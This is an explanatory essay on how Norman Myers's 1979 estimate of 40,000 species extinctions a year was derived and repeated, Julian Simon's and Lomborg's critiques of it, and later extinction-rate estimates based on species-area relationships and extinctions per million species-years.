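# Norman Myers's extinction-rate estimates, Julian Simon's critique, and how catastrophe numbers are made

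## Where did the figure of 40,000 species a year come from?

Norman Myers (1934–2019) was a British conservationist who lived in Kenya for more than thirty years and advised the United Nations and the World Bank. In 1979 he published *The Sinking Ark*, a book about the loss of wild species, especially in tropical forests. Mann (1991), in *Extinction*, a report for the journal *Science*, called it the first prominent book-length warning of mass extinction. Its opening pages gave a figure of 40,000 species lost a year, which became far better known than the book. Campaigners, politicians and journalists repeated the figure as a description of what was happening, while the American economist Julian Simon attacked it as a guess.

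The figure is an extinction rate, the number of species that die out each year. Biologists also give such rates as a share of all species. Both require an estimate of how many species are dying out, which is difficult to make.

### Why extinctions are hard to count

Most species have no name. *On the Termination of Species* (Gibbs 2001), a survey of the field in *Scientific American*, reported that taxonomists had named about 1.8 million. The Oxford zoologist Robert May guessed that there were seven million in total and thought anything from five to fifteen million credible. Even named species may be poorly known. Collectors had found some 40 percent of the 400,000 known beetle species at only one site each, so nobody could say how widely those beetles ranged or confirm that they were extinct. Two species of parasitic lice died out with the passenger pigeon in 1914, but in 2001 they were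 still missing from the lists kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN).

Extinction is also hard to prove, because it means searching everywhere a species might live. Myers wrote in Grist, an environmental magazine, that a four-year search for 266 species of freshwater fish in Peninsular Malaysia found only 122, yet all 266 still officially counted as living. Biologists have also made the opposite mistake, presuming the Bavarian vole extinct before it was found alive in 2001.

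A species is "committed to extinction" if it is still alive but biologists expect it to die out eventually because too little habitat is left. Meadows (1993) described giant rainforest trees left standing in cattle pasture, which may live for a century but will never reproduce because their pollinators have gone. Extinction figures differ greatly depending on whether they include such species or only those already extinct, and people who quote the figures often don't say which.

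Recorded extinctions include only named species that specialists have searched for and declared extinct, so they are a minimum. Any figure for all species has to be inferred. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Trends in Species Diversity*, most predictions combine an estimate of how many species live in tropical forest with an estimate of how fast the forest is disappearing.

### The passage in *The Sinking Ark*

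Myers gave his numbers on pages 4 and 5. Simon later quoted the passage at length in his chapter *Are Humans Causing Species Holocaust?*, so the steps are easy to follow.

Myers began with recorded extinctions. He wrote that people eliminated around 75 known species between 1600 and 1900, roughly one every four years, and had eliminated about 75 more since 1900, or one a year. Nearly all were mammals and birds, and Myers acknowledged that hardly anything was known about losses among other creatures.

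Myers then switched to counting all species, named and unnamed. In 1974 a gathering of scientists had "hazarded a guess" that their extinction rate could have reached 100 a year. Myers cited two pages of *Science* for this. Simon, in *The Statistical Flummery About Species Loss*, identified them as a news report by the journal's staff, with no research paper supporting the number. Myers thought 100 was too low because tropical moist forests alone were believed to hold between two and five million species, and if exploitation continued at the same pace, much of the virgin forest would probably be gone by 2000 and much of the rest badly degraded.

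At this point the million appears. "Let us suppose", Myers wrote, that the last quarter of the century sees the elimination of one million species, "a far from unlikely prospect". The rest is division:

1,000,000 species ÷ 25 years = 40,000 species per year

40,000 species ÷ 365 days ≈ 110 species per day

Myers assumed a total of one million extinctions and calculated the rate from it. The passage contains no derivation of that total from the two to five million forest species. One million is half of the lower figure and a fifth of the higher one, but Myers did not say there what share of the forest he expected to be lost, or how many species he expected to be lost with it.

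The 40,000 was also an average over a period that still had more than four-fifths left to run, and Myers expected the heaviest losses towards the end. His estimate for 1979 itself was far lower, at least one species a day, and he said only that this was "not unrealistic to suppose". His figures, converted to yearly rates, are as follows.

| Period | What Myers counted | His figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
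| 1600–1900 | Known species, mostly mammals and birds | One every four years | 0.25 |
| 1900 to the 1970s | Known species, mostly mammals and birds | About one a year | 1 |
| 1974 | All species | The scientists' guess | 100 |
| 1979 | All species | At least one a day | 365 or more |
| Late 1980s | All species | Possibly one an hour | About 8,800 |
| Average, 1975–2000 | All species | One million in 25 years | 40,000 |

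The last two rows are consistent only if extinctions were to rise sharply in the 1990s. Even at one species an hour, a higher rate than Myers suggested, about 123,000 species would have died out from the start of 1975 to the end of 1988. The other 877,000 would have had to die out in the remaining eleven years, at about 80,000 a year, or nine an hour. Myers did write that many more species could be lost in the 1990s than in the decades before. But anyone who quoted 40,000 as the rate for 1979 was using a number about a hundred times the minimum Myers gave for that year.

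### Did Myers have a calculation behind the million?

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, believed that he did. In her 1993 column she defended Myers against the charge of "pure conjecture" by listing the steps of his reasoning. Here they are with the arithmetic done again:

1. The Earth has 5 to 6 million species.
2. Two-thirds of them live in the tropics: 3.3 to 4 million. (Meadows has 3.5 to 4 million.)
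3. Half of those live in tropical rainforest: 1.7 to 2 million.
4. Between a third and a half of the rainforest will be gone by 2000.
5. Species disappear in proportion to the area cleared: 560,000 to 1 million.
6. As many as 400,000 more could disappear elsewhere.

On these assumptions, the total is between 560,000 extinctions, if no species are lost outside the rainforest, and 1.4 million. Meadows called one million a conservative estimate, but it is almost exactly in the middle of this range. Her daily rate of over 130 species, or about one every ten minutes, is also too high, because a million extinctions over 25 years is 110 a day, or one every thirteen minutes. A rate of 130 a day would require about 1.2 million extinctions over the same period.

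The estimate depends most on step 5. Ecologists normally expect the number of species to fall much more slowly than the area of habitat. Under their standard rule, as Gibbs reported, losing half of a forest eliminates about 16 percent of the species found only there. For two million rainforest species, that is a loss of about 320,000, compared with a million under a proportional rule.

It is doubtful that Myers reached his number this way. Meadows named no publication in which he set out the steps, and her inputs differ from his. In 1979 he estimated that tropical moist forests held two to five million species, while she assumed two million at most. Mann quoted him as warning of the loss of a quarter of all species and of "an extinction spasm accounting for 1 million species", which together imply a world total of about four million, also different from hers. By 1989, in a passage that Simon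 quoted, Myers was using a different rule, under which a habitat that has lost 90 percent of its area has lost half of its species.

When the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg complained that the 1979 estimate came with no supporting argument, Myers replied in Grist that it had been "strictly a first-cut assessment, preliminary and exploratory". He said he had put it forward mainly to get extinction onto scientific and political agendas, and he directed readers to his many later papers for better-documented estimates. He did not explain how he had reached the figure. The 1979 passage supports only the supposition, not the steps Meadows gives. She may have got those from Myers in person or from something else he wrote, or she may have worked out a plausible route to a number she already knew.

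Myers's later writing shows that he never treated 40,000 as the current rate. In *Mass extinction*, an article from about a decade after the book, he wrote that the leading forecasts, including his own, agreed on several species a day at the time (one or two thousand a year) and perhaps several an hour by 2000.

### From *Global 2000* to the fundraising letter

The figure of one million reached governments through *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. President Jimmy Carter ordered the report in May 1977 as a one-year study of population, resources and the environment up to the end of the century. It took three years and came out in July 1980. The biologist Thomas Lovejoy supplied the projection for species. He projected that about 15 percent of all species would be lost by 2000 with low deforestation, and perhaps 20 percent with high deforestation. His table ran from 437,000 to 1,875,000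 extinctions, out of a world total of 3 to 10 million species. He summarized it as at least 500,000 to 600,000 extinctions in two decades, or 25,000 to 30,000 a year.

Simon, an opponent of these estimates, found that the only published source Lovejoy gave for this table was *The Sinking Ark*. Lovejoy added the percentages and the two deforestation cases, which are absent from Myers's passage. Still, a reader looking for the evidence behind the government's projection would have been led to a book that based its own headline total on an assumption, introduced with "let us suppose".

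The deforestation figures were weak too. Marion Clawson, reviewing the report in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, noted that its forestry projection assumed a net loss of 18 to 20 million hectares of forest a year until 2000. According to a footnote in the report, a more widely used estimate for the tropics was 10 to 12 million, tropical governments put their own losses at 6.4 million, and two authors from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expected a fall to 4 million by 2000. Some of these figures covered different areas and periods, but Clawson could find no clear reason for the report's choice. He also doubted that the report's warning that its results were "projections, not forecasts" would do much good, because many passages sounded like forecasts and most people would read them that way.

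He was right about that. The summary's wording was "perhaps as many as 20 percent of all species on earth". Two months after publication, Cummings (1980) dropped the "perhaps as many as" and told readers of a local American paper that species might decrease dramatically, with 20 percent extinct by 2000. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a critical paper on the report and its reception, includes a scene set on a dying Earth in 2000, from which nearly 2 million species have vanished. That figure matches the top of Lovejoy's range.

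Campaigners used the same numbers to raise money. Simon quoted a World Wildlife Fund letter warning that "we may kill one-fifth of all species" within ten years. One-fifth was Lovejoy's upper estimate for a period twice as long. In another of the fund's letters, its president, Russell Train, said it had won support in Congress for renewing the Endangered Species Act mainly by telling members that some scientists believed up to a million species would be extinct by the end of the century unless governments acted. Train kept the qualifiers "up to" and "some scientists" but did not mention that the million had started as a supposition.

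Lomborg's chapter "Biodiversity" in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) traces the figure of 40,000 species a year from Myers through *Global 2000* to Al Gore, who repeated it in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, shortly before he became vice-president. This is the usual account, but the figure Lovejoy gave in *Global 2000* was a total for two decades, and Gore's yearly number is the one in Myers's *The Sinking Ark*.

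Myers's critics changed the meaning of his figure as freely as his admirers did. Lomborg opened his chapter with the statement that we lose about 40,000 species every year, and said Myers had told the world this in 1979. Spiked's *Extinct arguments* (2001), an approving article about Lomborg's book, had Myers arguing that 40,000 species "were being lost every year". Gibbs at least wrote that Myers had "guessed", but he gave the guess as 40,000 species that "lose their last member each year". As late as 2019, Reason's *Leaked U.N. Report Says a Million Species Are at Risk of Extinction* had Myers stating that 40,000 species a year "were going extinct". Each version turns an average over an imagined quarter-century into an observation about the present, which is easier to ridicule. By contrast, the science writer Matt Ridley, also a sceptic, quoted the supposition in full and called the number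 "more of an assumption". Myers himself added to the confusion in *Grist*, where he referred to it simply as his estimate of 40,000 species lost per year.

### The United Nations and 150 species a day

Since 2007, a similar number has largely replaced the figure of 40,000. On 22 May of that year, Ahmed Djoghlaf, executive secretary of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, wrote in *Message on the occasion of the International Day for biological diversity* (2007) that three species disappear every hour, up to 150 every day, and between 18,000 and 55,000 every year.

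These figures seem to conflict. Three species an hour is 72 a day, and the BBC's *Biodiversity loss*, a 2012 check of the claim, pointed to an apparent mathematical error. The yearly range may explain the difference. It works out to between about 49 and 150 species a day, so "up to 150" is the top of the range, and three an hour, or about 26,000 a year, falls within it. Djoghlaf seems to have given a middling estimate and a maximum without saying which was which.

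Djoghlaf (2007) did not keep the distinction himself. In a second statement the same day, 22 May, *Indigenous and Local Communities*, he said that 150 species perish each day. The news site Oneindia (2007) carried the first version on 23 May, and later repetition made the number seem more authoritative. Yale E360's *Global Extinction Rates* (2020) credited it to "scientists at the U.N. Convention on Biological Diversity", who had "concluded" it. BioNumbers, a Harvard reference database, lists it under *Number of species going extinct per day in the sixth (anthropocene) extinction*, taking it from the abstract of a 2017 article about de-extinction. HuffPost, in a passage that cites the UN Environment Programme, raised it to between 150 and 200.

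Djoghlaf's range may derive from Myers's estimate, but no document links them. Myers's 40,000 a year falls within the range, but so would many other guesses. Djoghlaf gave no source. Just before giving the numbers, he mentioned the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a survey of the world's ecosystems by 1,395 scientists, but the assessment's own estimate was only 24 species a day, according to Earth Wise's *Global Extinction Rates and Biodiversity* (2015).

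The hourly figure more likely comes from the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson. He estimated that the tropical rainforests were losing 27,000 species a year, which The Independent reported as three an hour. Others could check his method. He told Gibbs that clearing 1 percent of the tropical forest each year condemns about a quarter of 1 percent of species, or 25,000 a year out of ten million species worldwide.

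The upper figure of 150 species a day is harder to trace, but similar numbers had appeared well before 2007. The German Federal Agency for Nature Conservation's *Species extinction* (1997) lists a 1995 estimate of 3 to 130 species a day by a scientific council advising the German government. In August 1991 the *New York Times* reported that 50,000 species a year, about 137 a day, were "being doomed to eventual extinction", in an article quoted by What Is Missing?, an online memorial to lost species. Wilson's calculation also included species condemned to die out early, along with those that die out at once, whereas Djoghlaf presented his figure as species that die out each day.

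His successor at the convention, Braulio Dias, was more careful. He told the BBC in 2012 that estimates of the number of species on Earth ran from two million to over 30 or even 100 million, so "we don't have a good estimate to an order of magnitude of precision".

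## What did Julian Simon object to, and how did Myers answer?

Julian Simon (1932–1998) was a professor of business administration at the University of Maryland. He argued that population growth did far less harm than most environmentalists believed, and is best known for winning a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the price of five metals. He developed his critique of the extinction figures with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. As Simon records in *Curriculum Vitae by Subject*, their first joint chapter on the figures appeared in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), a collection of replies to *Global 2000*, and an article in *New Scientist* followed in May 1986. Simon and Myers published their debate as a book, *Scarcity or Abundance?*, in 1994, and Simon returned to the subject in *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996).

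Simon also wrote a newspaper version in September 1984, which a sceptics' newsletter later reprinted (The Arizona Skeptic's *About "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers" and "Truth Almost Extinct in Tales of Imperiled Species"* (1992)). In the article, he recalled presenting the critique at a meeting that Myers and Lovejoy attended. By his account, they found no statistical flaw in it but attacked his interpretation, motives and credentials.

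Simon made several separate claims, and some were much better than others.

### Did Myers inflate a guess?

In 1974, scientists guessed that extinctions could have reached 100 a year. Simon's main charge was that Myers, and then Lovejoy, took this upper limit, increased it, and based their projections on it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Assessing the Empirical Basis of the "Biodiversity Crisis"*, a summary of the critique for policymakers, repeats the charge that a guess of 100 became a projection of 40,000.

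Myers dismissed the guess of 100 as too low and presented his figure of a million as a consequence of forest loss, so he did not derive 40,000 from 100. Simon's readers in 1994 could not have known this from his chapter in the debate book, which quotes the passage at length but replaces the sentences about forests with an ellipsis, so that the guess of 100 runs straight into "Let us suppose". *Are Humans Causing Species Holocaust?*, his chapter in the 1996 book, restores most of the missing lines but follows them with the same accusation.

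Simon was still right that the million was a supposition. His better objection was that such a projection needs systematic evidence linking the amount of forest removed to the number of species lost. Neither Myers in 1979 nor Lovejoy in 1980 supplied any. Most of the serious argument in the following years was about that link.

Simon's own numbers were no better founded, since he gave no derivation for them. In 1984 he wrote that a fair reading of the data suggested a loss perhaps one-thousandth as large as a million species in two decades. That is 1,000 species, or 50 a year. Ten years later he wrote that a rate one-hundredth of Lovejoy's was just as believable. That would be 250 to 300 species a year.

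### Recorded extinctions as a forecast

Simon proposed starting from the recorded rate. He argued that, without other information, the best first forecast is that tomorrow's value will be the same as today's, and the second best is that the past trend will continue. Recorded extinctions were about one a year, so the first rule gives about 25 extinctions for the last quarter of the century.

The rule is sensible when nothing important has changed, but Myers's whole argument was that people were clearing tropical forest on a new scale. Also, nearly all the recorded extinctions were of birds and mammals. Simon admitted this and concluded that there was even less basis for estimating losses among other creatures. That is true, but it counts against his forecast too, because using one extinction a year as the rate for all species assumes that almost none die out unrecorded.

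Simon's use of the bird records was worse. He wrote that 94 of the 8,184 bird species alive in 1600 had since died out, but that there were also 400 species that did not exist in 1600, a net gain of about 300. Birds do not evolve into hundreds of new species in under four centuries. The extra species almost certainly came from new discoveries and from changes in how ornithologists divide birds into species.

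A better way to check the extinction figure would have been to make an independent estimate, as Max Singer did in a 1971 essay that The Arizona Skeptic printed alongside Simon's article. Singer was examining the claim that heroin addicts stole $2 billion to $5 billion worth of property a year in New York City. He made rough estimates of all the shoplifting, burglary and street robbery in the city, whoever committed it. The total was about $300 million, so the accepted figure had to be around ten times too high. Simon made no such estimate for extinctions, and he conceded that showing a conclusion to be unsupported may convince people less than producing contrary data.

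V. H. Heywood and S. N. Stuart did produce one, in *Tropical Deforestation and Species Extinction* (1992), a volume edited by T. C. Whitmore and J. A. Sayer. Simon said that the IUCN commissioned the book in response to questions that he and others had raised. Its chapters began as papers for a workshop at the general assembly that IUCN held in Perth, Australia, in late 1990, which neither confirms nor rules out his account. Heywood and Stuart took the recorded rate of about one bird or mammal a year and asked what it would mean if all other groups were equally likely to die out. Their result implies a total of about 13,000 bird and mammal species:

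1 extinction per year ÷ 13,000 species ≈ 0.0077 percent per year

0.0077 percent × 30,000,000 species ≈ 2,300 extinctions per year

They called this "a very significant and disturbing number", though much lower than most estimates of the previous decade. The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that insects and plants die out as readily as birds and mammals, which they noted some authors disputed. The other is that there are 30 million species, which was at the high end of the estimates then in use. With ten million species, the same method gives about 770 a year.

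Simon included the calculation in a long series of extracts from the book, which he thought vindicated him. It did in one respect, because recorded extinctions don't support Myers's leap to 40,000 a year. Myers's figures implied a world total of about four million species, so 40,000 extinctions a year would be 1 percent, about 130 times the rate that Heywood and Stuart used. But for four million species their method gives about 310 extinctions a year, which is close to Myers's minimum of one a day for 1979. Recorded extinctions therefore fit his estimate of the rate at the time quite well.

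### Puerto Rico, the eastern United States and Brazil

Simon's best evidence came from Ariel Lugo, an ecologist who worked for the US Forest Service in Puerto Rico. People had destroyed 99 percent of the island's primary, or never-cleared, forest. Yet Lugo (1989) reports in *Diversity of Tropical Species* that only seven of the island's 60 bird species, just under 12 percent, died out in 500 years. Myers had suggested in 1983 that an island would lose half of its forest species if people disrupted 90 percent of its forest and protected the rest.

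Total forest cover in Puerto Rico never fell below 10 to 15 percent, because it included secondary forest, which grows back after clearing, and the shade trees on coffee plantations. Both gave birds somewhere to live. Lugo thought that most estimates left out such refuges. According to the figures he used, 5.1 million of the 11.3 million hectares of mature tropical forest cleared each year were turning into secondary forest.

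Simon passed over Lugo's caveats. Lugo wrote that he used Caribbean examples "with trepidation", because frequent hurricanes may have left the islands with unusually hardy species. He also warned that prehistoric extinctions could change the result dramatically. In Hawaii, early settlers had wiped out about 40 bird species, roughly half of those on the islands, before anyone kept records. If something similar happened in Puerto Rico, the 60 species at the start of Lugo's count were only those that had survived the earlier extinctions.

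Simon also emphasized that Puerto Rico had 97 species of land bird in the 1980s, more than before Columbus. The increase came from species that already lived elsewhere, so it added nothing to the world's total. The island had also lost seven species, four of which had lived nowhere else.

Lugo, the scientist Simon cited most heavily against mass extinction, also recalculated Lovejoy's projection. He kept Lovejoy's assumption about how many species die out as forest disappears, but used deforestation rates several times lower. On those assumptions, tropical forests would lose about 9 percent of their species between 1980 and 2000, or 66,000 to 220,000 species. That is 3,300 to 11,000 a year, far below Lovejoy's figure but at least 66 times Simon's 50 a year. Lugo did not endorse these numbers, because nobody had established the relationship between forest loss and species loss by experiment,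 and he expected that allowing for forest recovery would lower them.

The eastern United States seemed to provide similar evidence. In the 1992 volume, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff noted that settlers had reduced its forests to 1 or 2 percent of their original extent, yet only three forest birds had died out. He asked why anyone would then predict massive extinction in the tropics. Simon's extract ends with that question. *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America* (1995) answers it by counting the birds that were at risk. Of about 200 species in the region, at most 28 lived nowhere else, and clearing every tree could have made only those extinct. The paper counts four extinctions, more than it predicted from forest loss. Small areas of tropical forest often have hundreds of bird species found nowhere else, so the small number of extinctions in the eastern United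 States is little reason to expect few in the tropics.

The evidence from Brazil's Atlantic coast is harder to dismiss, because many species are found only there and most of the forest has gone. K. S. Brown and G. G. Brown reported in the 1992 volume that a group of zoologists could not find one known animal species there that they could properly declare extinct. Biologists had also rediscovered several birds and six butterflies they had presumed lost.

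Myers had used the same forest in his answer to the critics four years earlier. In *Mass extinction*, he invited anyone who doubted the data to consider Atlantic Brazil, Madagascar and western Ecuador, which together had 12,400 plant species found nowhere else. He applied the rule from his island example and calculated that 6,200 of these species were lost. Assuming at least 20 animal species for each plant species, he calculated that about 124,000 animal species were lost as well. Brazil accounted for 2,500 of the lost plant species and, by the same ratio, 50,000 of the lost animal species.

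This was a great improvement on his 1979 estimate, because readers could check each step. The results could be consistent with what the zoologists found, since Myers was counting species "eliminated or on verge of extinction", and Brown and Brown accepted that some of Brazil's surviving species might be close to extinction. But Myers then spread the whole total over 50 years, presented it as a rate of elimination of one plant species every three days, and called this "solid empirical evidence". He had evidence for the plant counts and forest areas, but the extinctions were a prediction, and zoologists had found none among known animals in the one region where they had looked.

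### Four predictions out of twenty-two

Other predictions of the period were no better documented. For his 1991 report in *Science*, Mann used two lists of published extinction estimates, one by Lugo and one by the political scientist Richard Tobin. Only four of the 22 predictions were explained well enough for others to examine. The rest offered anecdotes or no support. The totals also differed widely, with Myers expecting the loss of a quarter of all species by 2000 and Ehrlich and Wilson expecting 2 to 3 percent. Wilson agreed that more data were needed, but called the problem "absolutely undeniable", cited hundreds of anecdotal reports, and said that people were easily eliminating 100,000 species a year.

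Simon was right about documentation, and several biologists agreed with him. In 1991 Mann quoted Lugo, the zoologist Michael Mares and Patrick Kangas, who was then doing fieldwork in Belize. All three wanted to protect tropical forests. Kangas pleaded with Mann not to portray him as in favour of cutting them down, and Mares feared that people would stop listening if the predicted extinctions failed to appear. Meadows (1993) was therefore mistaken about the doubters when she wrote that everyone sounding the alarm was an ecologist and that the doubters couldn't tell a woodpecker from a cockatoo.

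### Can a government act without a number?

Simon's other claims were about policy. He wrote that many biologists admitted the numbers were very uncertain but held that the right policies would be the same even if the numbers were wrong by several orders of magnitude. He asked why, in that case, they mentioned any numbers at all, and answered that large numbers frighten the public. Myers's remark in Grist about getting extinction onto the agenda nearly confirms this.

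It was a fair question. A government deciding how much land to protect, and at what cost, has good reason to care whether the world is losing 40 species a year or 40,000, but it may not need to know whether the figure is 20,000 or 40,000. A wide range with its assumptions stated would have been enough for most purposes and much easier to defend.

Simon wrote that if something is unknowable with current techniques, there is "no warrant for any public actions whatsoever". He compared protecting uncounted species to protecting the angels on the head of a pin, then suggested that child abuse might be a more apt analogy. People know that it happens, he argued, but without solid information it would be unscientific to say how much. The analogy defeats his argument, because governments act against child abuse without knowing the total. Similarly, a biologist who has no idea of the global extinction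 rate can still know that clearing a particular forest would destroy species found nowhere else. Simon wrote in the same chapter that he was not opposing all protection.

In 1989 Myers conceded that there was no way of knowing the actual extinction rate in tropical forests, "nor can we even make an accurate guess". He thought biologists could still make useful assessments from species counts and the area of forest lost. In another article that year, which the editor of The Arizona Skeptic quoted in a footnote, he put the rate at at least 1,000 species a year and possibly several thousand. Heywood and Stuart's estimate of 2,300 is in the same range.

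Myers did not accept that caution meant choosing a low figure. In the 1994 debate, in a passage he reprinted in Grist, he argued that a low estimate "may fail to reflect the real situation just as much" as a high one. He was right, and this is the best reply to Simon's preference for the recorded rate, because an estimate that leaves out every unrecorded extinction is almost certain to be too low. But the argument does not support any particular high number.

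Myers also wanted to put the burden of proof on the sceptics. Because extinction is irreversible and so hard to prove, he thought biologists should presume a species extinct if nobody had seen it for decades, unless sceptics could show otherwise. Irreversibility is a good reason to protect a species before its decline is certain, and Myers had much the stronger case on this point, but it is a poor reason to count the species as extinct. His rule would have counted Brazil's rediscovered butterflies as extinct, and also a Madagascan lemur that Simon mentioned, which nobody had seen since 1964 until a primatologist went looking for it.

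### Lomborg revives the argument

Bjørn Lomborg began his research after reading an interview with Simon. His attack on the 40,000 figure in *Biodiversity* relied on some of the same evidence, including Puerto Rico and the findings of Heywood and Stuart. Myers complained in Grist that Lomborg had ignored more than 80 papers he had published on biodiversity since 1979. He said that specialists such as Storrs Olson had repeatedly rebutted Lugo's findings, and that Lomborg had missed the importance of the word "recorded" when Heywood and Stuart wrote that recorded extinctions were few. The complaint about the papers was fair, because by 2001 a critic of extinction science needed to address much better estimates than the one in *The Sinking Ark*.

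Lomborg did give a rate, 0.7 percent of species over the next 50 years, or 0.014 percent a year. Wilson, also writing in Grist, called it ten times smaller than the most conservative estimates by authorities in the field. That is inconsistent with his own figures. He put the rate before humans existed at very roughly 0.0001 percent a year and current estimates at 100 to 10,000 times that, which makes the lowest estimate 0.01 percent, slightly below Lomborg's. Wilson favoured 0.1 percent. He argued that recorded bird extinctions, at 0.01 to 0.03 percent a year, would be far higher if conservationists had not rescued many species at the last moment.

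If there are ten million species, Wilson's rate means 10,000 extinctions a year, about seven times the 1,400 under Lomborg's. Lomborg's rate was nearly twice the one Heywood and Stuart had used in 1992.

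## How many species are really being lost?

Ecologists estimate extinction rates mainly from the area of habitat cleared or from recorded extinctions in well-studied groups such as birds. Both methods give estimates below Myers's 40,000 species a year, but by very different margins.

### Predicting losses from cleared habitat

Larger areas hold more species. The species–area relationship expresses this as

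S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the region and group, and z determines how quickly species accumulate as the area grows. To predict extinctions, ecologists use the relationship in reverse:

share of species lost = 1 − (area left ÷ original area)^z

If z is 0.25, clearing half of a forest removes 1 − 0.5^0.25 of its species, or 16 percent, the figure Gibbs reported. If losses were proportional to area, it would remove 50 percent. Clearing 90 percent of the forest removes 44 percent of the species, and clearing 99 percent removes 68 percent, so many of the losses come when the last remnants are cleared. Myers's later rule, that a habitat loses half its species when it loses 90 percent of its area, corresponds to a z of 0.3.

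The choice of z makes a large difference. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for birds, ants and plants. Over that range, clearing half a forest removes between 13 and 43 percent of its species.

The formula also doesn't show when species will die out, so its result includes surviving species that are committed to extinction. Ecologists call their eventual loss an extinction debt, and *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* lists the neglect of time among the method's main limitations. Dividing the result by the years of clearing therefore gives the rate at which clearing commits species to extinction, which may be much higher than the rate at which species are dying out.

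Even on that generous basis, Myers's million is hard to reach. If tropical forests held five million species found nowhere else, the top of his range, people would have had to clear 59 percent of the forest to condemn a million of them. With two million species, the bottom of his range, they would have had to clear 94 percent. But according to *Economic factors*, people cut only a quarter of all tropical forest in the 27 years after governments ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity. With z at 0.25, that condemns 7 percent of the forest's species, or between 5,000 and 13,000 a year across Myers's range.

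In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Nature* that the species-area method always overestimates extinction. A surveyor has to find only one individual to add a species to an area's list, but loggers have to clear everywhere the species lives to make it extinct, which is usually a larger area. He and Hubbell proposed counting only the species confined to the cleared land.

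Several ecologists objected to He and Hubbell's claim. Brooks, Brook and colleagues (2011) complained in *Extinctions* that the pair had not tested it against real data on global extinctions or threatened species. In *Extinction and climate change*, Thomas and Williamson (2012) thought the pair's estimates were biased and their data unsuitable. H. M. Pereira and colleagues argued that the answer depends on where in a region the clearing happens. He and Hubbell rejected this argument in *He and Hubbell reply*.

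Pereira seems to have been right. Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, simulated habitat loss for amphibians, birds and mammals in nine regions on four continents. Species losses were highest when the clearing moved inward from a region's edges, lower when it spread outward from the centre, and lowest when it was scattered at random. The species–area method could therefore underestimate losses as well as overestimate them. With inward clearing, species losses were almost proportional to the area lost, as Meadows had assumed in her defence of Myers. Her assumption was extreme, but it would be roughly correct for some patterns of clearing.

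Real forests are lost in all these ways at once, so the best check is to compare predictions with what happened. In their *Science* review *The biodiversity of species and their rates of extinction, distribution, and protection*, Pimm and colleagues (2014) reported excellent agreement in several places, including for the few birds that died out in the eastern United States. In Brazil's Atlantic forest and on the islands of Southeast Asia, where the clearing was more recent, the predictions matched the number of threatened species. This is weaker support, because some threatened species will survive. Pimm and colleagues also noted that six sets of projections for future extinctions differed a hundredfold.

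### Counting extinctions in well-known groups

Recorded extinctions avoid these problems, at least for groups that specialists have searched for. Biologists compare groups of different sizes using extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), where one species-year is one species existing for one year.

Pimm and colleagues started the count for each species in the year that taxonomists described it. Taxonomists have described 1,230 bird species since 1900, and 13 of them are now extinct or possibly extinct. Together the 1,230 had accumulated 98,334 species-years by the time of the review:

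13 ÷ 98,334 × 1,000,000 ≈ 132 E/MSY

The same calculation for other groups gave these results:

| Group | Described before 1900 (E/MSY) | Described since 1900 (E/MSY) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 49 | 132 |
| Amphibians | 66 | 107 |
| Mammals | 72 | 243 |

The average is about 100 E/MSY. If there are eight million species, that is 800 extinctions a year. Myers's estimate of 40,000 a year is 5,000 E/MSY if there are eight million species, or about 7,300 if there are 5.5 million, the middle of the range Meadows used.

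The total number of species is very uncertain, but not uncertain enough to account for Myers's figure of 40,000 extinctions a year. May (2011), in *Why Worry about How Many Species and Their Loss?*, cited estimates from 3 million to 100 million species. At 100 extinctions per million species per year (100 E/MSY), that range gives 300 to 10,000 extinctions a year. Reaching 40,000 would require 400 million species.

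The dispute between Wilson and Lomborg also looks rather different in this unit. Lomborg's 0.014 percent a year is 140 E/MSY, somewhat higher than the average Pimm and colleagues calculated 13 years later. Wilson's preferred 0.1 percent a year is 1,000 E/MSY.

Pimm and colleagues thought their own figure was too low. Recently described species are usually rarer than those described earlier and have died out faster, as the table shows, and species still without names are probably even rarer. Many will have died out before anyone described them. But the rates for birds, mammals and amphibians may not hold for other groups. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites a current rate for plants of only 18 to 26 E/MSY.

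News reports often compare the current rate with the background rate, the rate expected without human influence. Pimm and colleagues put the background rate at about 0.1 E/MSY, so the current rate is roughly 1,000 times higher. The evidence for their figure is indirect. Mammal fossils show about 0.165 extinctions of genera (groups of closely related species) per million genera per year, and the rates for several groups of marine invertebrates are 0.01 or lower. Studies of living groups suggest that the number of species typically grew at a net rate of 0.06 to 0.2 per million species per year. Since there is no sign that species numbers were in widespread decline before humans, Pimm and colleagues reasoned that the extinction rate was generally lower than this growth rate.

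They called 0.1 an order-of-magnitude estimate. An earlier benchmark was 1 E/MSY, which would put the same modern extinctions at only 100 times the background rate. The multiple therefore depends as much on estimates of extinction in the distant past as on current extinctions, and lowering the background estimate from 1 to 0.1 raises it tenfold even if current extinctions stay the same.

### Snails, insects and other neglected groups

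The IUCN's list of recorded extinctions is short, with about 927 species from about 1500 to 2025, according to *Evolving conservation*. Most invertebrates leave no trace when they die out, but snails leave shells. According to *Extinction accounts*, shell collections point to at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the IUCN lists.

Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, used land snails and slugs to estimate losses in all groups. Cowie's employer, the University of Hawaii, reported an estimated loss of 7.5 to 13 percent of the two million known species since 1500, or 150,000 to 260,000 species. That is at least 160 times the IUCN's count. Over 500 years, the estimated loss averages 300 to 520 species a year, or 150 to 260 E/MSY. Applied to eight million species, the same rate gives 1,200 to 2,100 a year, at most about a twentieth of Myers's figure.

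*A review of recent and future marine extinctions* notes that the estimate may well be too high. Island snails are unusually vulnerable and face risks that a beetle ranging over half a continent doesn't. In one snail family, the Amastridae, 94 percent of species are extinct.

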